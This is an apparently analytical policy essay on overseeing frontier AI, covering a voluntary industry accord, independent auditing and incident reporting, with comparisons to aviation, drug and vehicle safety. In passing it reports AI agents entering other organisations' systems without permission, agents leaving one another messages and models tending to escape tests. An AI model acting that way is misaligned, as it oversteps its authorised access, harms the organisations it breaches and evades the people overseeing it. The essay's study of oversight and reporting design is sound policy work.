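*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, offers unusually good evidence from outside AI on who should pay auditors. It describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the real ones were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central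 fund and had others recheck some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the factories they audited polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show that payment alone mattered. Smoke is also easier to measure than a model's tendency to escape from a test. But the arrangement would be easy to copy. The six signatories could pay into a fund, and someone else could assign the auditors. The companies would lose little besides the ability to choose their own auditors, and customers would learn something useful about any company that objected strongly.

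Under the accord, a company can keep the audit results private. Some secrecy is necessary, because a full audit might explain how to get past a safeguard. Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn From the Oversight Board* describes a possible model in Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts on its social networks. The article recommends that AI companies set up independent bodies whose funding they can't withdraw and whose members they can't remove without cause. Such a body would publish the reasons for its decisions, and the company would have to respond publicly. An auditor could work in the same way and publish the overall result, the assurance level and any problem the company hasn't fixed within a set period.

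Most of the designs let the developer decide whether to stop a release. The government's informal power to stop one is quick but unpredictable, while a court order would be fairer but slower. A reasonable compromise would let officials impose a short pause, perhaps two weeks, which ends unless a judge extends it. The Center for American Progress calls for a similar temporary power, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts.

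The proposed partnerships are weakest at representing the people AI harms. The Super Intelligence Force has the job of coordinating with consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as companies, but this doesn't give them a right to see incident reports. Meta's Oversight Board at least hears appeals from ordinary users. A similar body for AI could also take complaints from bystanders, such as an applicant rejected by hiring software, and require the developer to search its records for similar cases. The search would be the most valuable part, because the applicant can't do it.

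### How companies kept earlier promises

The accord is at least the third large set of voluntary promises about AI safety. In July 2023, seven companies made commitments to the Biden White House, including on outside testing, information sharing and model security, and nine more joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83%. The average for protecting model parameters from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

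These scores partly measure openness, so a company that guards its models well but doesn't describe how would get a low mark, even if it has sensible reasons not to. But outsiders can't give credit for work they can't see, which is also a problem for the accord.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish policies for dealing with severe risks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts 12 of these 20 companies (60%) that have done so. The 12 include most of the leading American developers, so the published policies probably cover more than 60% of the most capable models.

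Companies that publish safety policies may also fail to follow them or later weaken them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published its safety documentation only weeks later. Sixty British members of parliament accused the company of breaking the Seoul pledge, which Google denied. In February 2026, *TIME* reported that Anthropic had dropped the best-known promise in its policy, which was not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safeguards were adequate. Anthropic argued that it made little sense to stop alone while competitors raced ahead.

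That reasoning is understandable, and it is the main weakness of a promise by a single company. The accord could be stronger because rivals made the same promise together, but each will want to know that the others are keeping it. If Anthropic can't see OpenAI's audit, and neither can see xAI's, they will be tempted to assume the worst and cut corners first. Sharing or publishing the audits would be in the companies' own interest.

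Voluntary promises may still have some value. The 2023 commitments covered outside testing, and a year later OpenAI and Anthropic both signed agreements with the US government's testers, though nobody knows how much of this they would have done anyway. The record suggests that companies tend to keep promises that are cheap or visible to customers, and are much less reliable about expensive ones.

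### The case for partnership

The accord's supporters can reply that the alternatives are slow. The accord came roughly ten weeks after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face breach. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021 but could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until August 2026. In that time, AI systems that had struggled to write a good paragraph became able to break into companies. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step", though Londono thinks it leaves other questions open.

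They can also argue that developers know things a regulator doesn't. Sharma, a critic of the companies, writes that even at its best the government "lacks the agility and expertise" to solve the problem alone. Developers have the logs, the unreleased models and most of the people who understand them. The UK institute's tests of OpenAI's biological safeguards relied on the company's cooperation, and a company that expects a fine for each flaw has less reason to cooperate. A law that fixed particular tests in 2023 would probably not have covered agents that leave one another messages.

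David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented the accord as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who signed it, called it only "a start". Amodei's description fits the evidence better. The companies' speed, expertise and access are strong reasons to let them run the first two layers and help write the standards. But they don't justify letting a company choose its own auditor or keep the results private, because an auditor paid from a central fund would see the same logs and could start just as soon.

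The Seoul pledge offers some hope that a voluntary promise can become a legal requirement. Sixteen months after companies promised to publish their safety policies, California's SB 53 required large frontier developers to do so. Many of them had already written one, so the law required little that was new and legislators had real examples to work from. The accord allows for the same path: "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If the signatories begin their audits before California votes on the Assure Act, legislators can see what an audit costs and how much it finds.

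## What do aviation, medicine and road safety show about shared monitoring?

Airlines, drug companies and carmakers also sell products whose faults may appear only in use, and governments have run systems for reporting those faults for decades. Proposals for AI often borrow from these systems, especially aviation's. Some have worked very well, but others have failed to detect disasters, so it matters which parts AI regulators copy.

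### Aviation: reports without punishment

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) describes how this accident led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened in April 1976.

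Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew use ASRS to report mistakes and hazards in confidence. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, helps fund the system but doesn't run it. According to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA, the FAA asked NASA to collect the reports because it recognised that people wouldn't trust a programme run by the agency that could punish them.

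Two analysts screen each report within five working days and may phone the reporter for details. They remove anything that could identify the reporter, and NASA eventually destroys the original report. If a report describes a serious hazard, they alert whoever can fix it. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted marking that crews might misread in bad weather.

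NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* gives the terms of the legal protection. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident and didn't reveal a lack of competence;
- the FAA had found no violation by the same person in the previous five years;
- the person sent in the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it.

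This immunity protects only individuals who made an honest mistake, and it stops applying once there has been an accident.

Monthly reports to ASRS have grown from about 400 in the early days to more than 10,000 in a typical month, and the total has passed 2.3 million. ASRS has issued over 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. But the number of reports is a poor measure of danger. It fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic stopped much of the world's flying.

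ASRS can't order anyone to fix anything. It may also be understaffed. An old InvestigateWest article reported that ASRS fully processed only 20% of reports and that its funding had been flat since 1997. NASA calls the number of crashes ASRS has prevented "unknowable".

The FAA and the aviation industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team in 1997. Its members study accidents and shared flight data, agree on the most serious risks, and develop fixes that airlines adopt voluntarily. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) describes how pooled data showed that cockpit terrain alarms were sometimes going off without good reason and that pilots were becoming desensitised to them. The team found the causes and developed two fixes, after which reports of false alarms fell.

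US commercial aviation has become much safer. It averaged six fatal accidents a year in 1994–96, according to GAO, the congressional auditor. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) counts 65 airline accidents over 23 years, or about three a year, even though it includes accidents that destroyed an aircraft without killing anyone. According to the FAA, the risk of death fell 83% between 1998 and 2008.

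How much credit the team deserves is less clear. NHTSA (2016), the US road-safety regulator, attributes the whole 83% to the team. The FAA is more careful and also credits new aircraft, regulations and "other activities". These causes are hard to separate. For example, the team promoted the terrain alarms and the FAA made them compulsory.

Flying was also getting safer before the team existed. *Steady Improvement* (Werfelman, 2024) reports a study that found the risk of dying on a scheduled passenger flight had halved every decade for five decades. On that trend, US risk would have fallen by about 50% between 1998 and 2008. It actually fell to about a third of the level the trend predicts. The team may deserve a good part of the credit for that difference, but probably not all of it.

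Fatal accidents are also so rare that one can sharply change the death rate. *Increase Aviation Safety* (2021), a federal progress report, gives between 0.1 and 0.76 deaths per 100 million people on board for 2016 to 2020. US airlines carry roughly a billion people a year, so a crash that killed 64 people would raise the rate to about 6.

NASA also runs a close-call reporting system for American railways, modelled on ASRS. Wei and Heim report in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that only 23 of about 800 railway companies had joined by 2022, and that some left because they thought it was ineffective. NASA's neutrality and experience weren't enough to persuade most companies to join.

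### Medicine: finding a signal among the reports

Drug manufacturers must report serious side effects to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), while doctors and patients can do so voluntarily. Most side effects never reach a regulator. In 2006 Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies in the journal *Drug Safety* and found that a median of 94% of side effects went unreported. For serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was still about 85%.

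Regulators can learn something from the remaining few per cent by comparing drugs with one another. Suppose the FDA has 200 reports about a new drug, of which 10 mention liver failure. It has 100,000 reports about all other drugs, of which 1,000 mention liver failure. The *proportional reporting ratio* is

(10/200) / (1,000/100,000) = 5% / 1% = 5.

Liver failure is five times as common among reports about the new drug as among the others. A widely used rule treats a result as a possible signal if there are at least three cases, the ratio is at least 2, and a statistical test makes chance an unlikely explanation. Somebody then has to investigate. The ratio doesn't measure the drug's risk, because it doesn't account for how many people took the drug. A news story about liver failure could also raise the ratio by encouraging doctors to report it.

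Shared monitoring works best for rare and distinctive harms. The US licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach virus, in August 1998. By July 1999 the vaccine reporting system had received 15 reports of babies with a type of bowel blockage, and officials recommended suspending its use. The manufacturer withdrew it that October. Later research put the risk at roughly one extra case per 10,000 babies, too rare for pre-release trials to measure reliably.

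A system for reporting suspicious events is of little use if each event looks ordinary, as happened with the painkiller Vioxx. The drug went on sale in 1999 and raised the risk of heart attacks, but heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so a doctor had little reason to suspect the drug in any one case. The manufacturer withdrew it in 2004, after a controlled trial confirmed the danger. An FDA scientist and his colleagues later estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

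Health authorities have partly solved this by looking for harm in medical records instead of waiting for reports. The Vaccine Safety Datalink uses records from large healthcare organisations, so its researchers know how many people received a vaccine and can check repeatedly whether those people fall ill more often than expected. Outside experts can help too. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues describe RADAR, a project in which academics investigated cases themselves and identified some dangerous drug reactions sooner than the FDA did alone.

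**AI-enabled devices.** The FDA's device reports mostly describe malfunctions, injuries and deaths. They work better for an infusion pump that stops than for AI software that becomes less accurate. Suppose a hospital buys a new scanner, and the software that reads its scans starts missing 8% of tumours instead of 5%. Nothing has visibly broken, and each missed tumour looks like an error doctors also make. Researchers who examined adverse-event data for about 950 AI-enabled devices approved from 2010 to 2023 concluded that the reporting system was insufficient for judging the devices' safety and effectiveness.

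Hospitals have the same difficulty. A specialist quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* says there is still no standard way to detect when AI contributed to a safety event. ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, has run a confidential channel for reporting problems with medical technology since 1972. HIT Consultant reports that ECRI has opened the channel to AI incidents, and that its engineers and clinicians will investigate each one and follow up with the hospital. That is more promising than another database, because somebody would check whether the software was at fault.

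### Road safety: crashes that companies must report

In June 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving self-driving cars and cars with driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a person supervises. Companies had to report a driver-assistance crash if the system had been on within 30 seconds of impact and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, involved a pedestrian or cyclist, set off an airbag or left a vehicle needing a tow. The threshold was lower for self-driving cars, for which companies had to report most crashes that did any damage.

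The 30-second rule is clever because companies don't have to decide whether the software caused a crash before reporting it. If they did, they would have an obvious reason to blame the driver.

Gailmard and colleagues praise the order's one-day reporting deadline, but since June 2025 NHTSA has given companies five days to report serious crashes. Companies also no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash just because a vehicle was towed, and self-driving companies don't have to report minor damage below $1,000. These changes probably lose little useful information about individual crashes, but they make it harder to compare years, because a drop in reported crashes after June 2025 may only reflect the new thresholds.

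Comparing companies is harder still. NHTSA's first data release, in June 2022, listed 392 crashes involving driver-assistance systems over about ten months, 273 of them in Teslas. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, whereas some other carmakers might learn of a crash only if a customer complained. NHTSA also didn't know how many miles people had driven with each system switched on. The company with the best monitoring could therefore look the most dangerous, and the same can happen with AI developers.

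Companies can also leave the most serious facts out of their reports. In October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise's report to NHTSA omitted the dragging. The company later paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty, as well as a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report. The reporting duty had some effect because the authorities could obtain video of the crash and punish the omission, whereas the developer of an AI agent may have the only record of what the agent did.

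### Accident boards: investigating without blame

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents but does not regulate anyone. It can demand records and testimony. It invites the manufacturer, the airline and the unions to supply technical help, but its own staff write the analysis. The board looks for the probable cause and recommends changes. US law bars the use of its report as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so victims who sue need other evidence. ETSC's *Independence in Investigation of Transport Accidents* (2019), a briefing from a European road-safety group, argues that independent investigations are valuable because their only task is to establish the truth.

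Fielding, Lo and Yang (2010), in *The National Transportation Safety Board*, call the board's recommendations remarkably effective at reducing deaths "when adopted by regulatory agencies and the transportation industry". That condition matters because the FAA has to answer a recommendation but doesn't have to follow it.

In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB found that helicopters and airliners had come close to each other there more than 15,000 times in roughly the previous three years. According to Starling Insights' *How Systemic Failures Caused a Deadly Aircraft Collision* (2026), the board called the accident "100% preventable" and criticized the FAA most sharply. Aviation had the near-miss data that AI lacks, but the people who could have changed the helicopter route didn't act in time.

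Stein and colleagues write that accident boards have sharply reduced deaths across modes of transport, but only in high-income countries. Stein and Dunlop repeat this claim. If they are right, this is an important warning for AI, because models reach nearly every country and few countries could afford a specialist board.

The evidence that accident boards fail in poor countries looks thin. Stein and colleagues cite Fielding and colleagues, whose paper is about the American board, and one rich country's success can't show how boards perform in poor ones. Trends in road deaths seem to be weak evidence too. The National Academies report that deaths per person fell by 43% in France and 27% in the United States between 1975 and 1998, while they rose by 243% in China, but China was also acquiring cars quickly, which could explain some of the rise. Britain made its roads safer without an accident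 board for them. When the UK government's *Deepening our understanding of road traffic collisions* appeared, Britain had a separate independent branch for investigating accidents in each of air, sea and rail, but none for road crashes.

Some evidence from aviation counts against the claim about high-income countries. AVweb's *Some Say FAA Safety Goals Achieved*, an article from about 2006, reports that the risk of dying on a flight in developing countries had fallen from one in 500,000 to one in 2 million in ten years. The claim is therefore unproven. A more modest version is plausible: an investigation saves lives only if an agency has the money and legal power to act on it, and such agencies are more common in rich countries.

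### The Boeing 737 MAX: a partnership that failed

The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it lets manufacturers' employees do some of the checking on its behalf. The reasons for letting AI companies check themselves are much the same.

This arrangement failed to stop a fatal design on the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing had added software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. During development, Boeing made the software much more powerful, but some of the FAA staff assessing the aircraft didn't know this. Pilots' manuals didn't explain MCAS. Faulty sensor readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

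A congressional committee found that Boeing had withheld crucial information, and that some Boeing employees who represented the FAA had known of problems but hadn't passed them on. These employees were supposed to work for the public, but Boeing paid them and controlled their careers. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they had felt undue pressure.

The FAA also failed after the danger became visible. After the first crash, it estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came about three months after that estimate. In 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over who may act on its behalf and barred companies from interfering with those people.

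The FAA had used delegation for decades while flying became much safer, so the MAX doesn't prove that delegation always fails. But it is a clear warning about the internal teams in the White House accord, and someone outside the company needs to be able to hear from those teams directly.

### Which conditions AI meets

The systems that worked each had an event that people could count, a measure of how much activity produced it, protection for the people reporting it, and an authority that could require repairs. No single organisation supplied all four. In US aviation, NASA collects confidential reports, the NTSB investigates accidents, and the FAA orders repairs.

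| Condition | Airlines | Drugs | Automated vehicles | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countable event | Accidents and near-collisions | Deaths and diagnoses, often with an unclear cause | Crashes with the system recently on | Break-ins by agents, but not gradual harm |
| Known amount of use | Flights and passengers | Prescriptions or medical records | Miles, for some companies | Mostly known only to companies |
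| Protected reporters | Individual staff | Some protection for voluntary reporters | None; companies must report | Very limited |
| Authority over repairs | FAA | FDA | NHTSA | EU AI Office; unclear in the US |

A rule like NHTSA's would work well for AI agents. It could require a developer to report whenever its agent entered another organisation's system without permission, whether or not anyone had proved harm. That would have covered the incidents involving Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal. Aviation also partly solves the problem of counting one failure that harms many people. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team weights each accident by the share of people on board who died, and expresses the total in full planeloads. An AI database could similarly record each failure as one incident and separately record how many people it harmed and how badly.

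Emotional dependence is more like the Vioxx problem. At the worldwide suicide rate of about 9 per 100,000 people a year, about 2,000 ChatGPT users would die by suicide each week even if the chatbot had no effect. Researchers would therefore need something closer to the Vaccine Safety Datalink, with users' consent and a comparison group.

**Measuring use.** Mengesha and colleagues showed that AI incident counts need usage figures beside them. Developers could provide these fairly easily for closed models, for example as the number of hours that agents ran with internet access. Nobody has these figures for open-weight models, but analysts could still use the drug regulators' ratio, which doesn't need them. If 5% of complaints about one chatbot concerned wrong drug doses, compared with 1% for the others, that would be worth investigating, although publicity could distort this comparison too.

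**Protecting reporters.** The Aviation Safety Reporting System protects individual staff, whereas most proposals for an AI safe harbour would protect companies. A pilot usually gains nothing from the mistake they report, but a developer may profit from releasing a model quickly, so the developer has a weaker claim to leniency.

A closer copy of ASRS would take confidential reports from engineers. In late May 2026, one team at OpenAI saw some of the agents' unauthorised activity, weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. If an engineer on that team could have sent a protected report to a neutral agency, outsiders might have started asking questions in time. Human reports matter even when companies have good monitoring software. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

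Such a system would be harder to run than ASRS. Only a few teams at an AI company could have seen any given problem, so removing a reporter's name may not hide who wrote the report. Wei and Heim add that unions help run some of aviation's other voluntary programmes, while AI companies have almost no unions. They also doubt that AI companies, which compete fiercely, would share information as airlines do, and warn that too friendly a relationship between the industry and its regulator could let the industry capture the regulator.

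The EU has the clearest authority to require repairs to general-purpose models, while US powers are improvised. AI has no equivalent of the US National Transportation Safety Board. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that specialist teams investigate the incidents in aviation's records, while AI incident databases have no such investigators. *Beyond Training* (2026) favours separating reporting from liability, as aviation does, and having independent investigation authorities, but warns that none of its comparisons provides a complete template.

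One reason is that AI changes faster than aircraft do. An aircraft type may fly for decades, so a lesson that takes a year to learn is still useful. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that AI's abilities change quickly and that people disagree more about what to measure than they do about an aircraft's airworthiness. The NTSB took about a year to reach its conclusions on the Washington collision, and many AI models would be out of date by then. But it issued urgent recommendations about the helicopter route within six weeks, and an AI board could also issue urgent recommendations before finishing an investigation.

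### Stanford's proposal

Gailmard and colleagues at Stanford compared 11 reporting systems and proposed one for AI. Developers would have to report a short list of severe events, such as safety-critical failures and security breaches. Users and businesses could voluntarily report less serious events. The government would review the list regularly, protect companies that reported promptly and honestly, and publish anonymised data.

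Starting with a short list makes sense because a vague one would give companies room to avoid reporting. Wei and Heim describe how some US states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their data-breach laws, and companies used the exemption even when the thieves had also stolen the key. States that closed the loophole then had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about breaches.

The Stanford team would also send reports to existing agencies where possible, with those about medical AI going to the FDA and those about cars to NHTSA. This is cheaper than building a new agency, and the FDA already has the expertise to recognize a dangerous dose. It works less well for a general chatbot that might both give medical advice and encourage a delusion. Someone would have to receive the reports that fit no existing agency and notice when several agencies were dealing with the same model.

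Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a policy brief by members of the same team, argues that such a system doesn't necessarily need a new agency or massive spending. That is probably true of the mandatory part, since severe incidents should be few, but the voluntary part could become expensive. If one in a million of ChatGPT's weekly users filed a report each week, the system would receive about 5,200 reports a month from that product alone, roughly half as many as ASRS receives.

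Near-misses would add many more reports. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that in healthcare they can be up to 300 times as common as harmful events. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) accordingly advises governments to weigh the reliability of reports against the cost of processing them. Software could sort the reports and group similar ones, but experts would still have to investigate the important cases. The government would need to hire those experts before inviting the public to submit reports.
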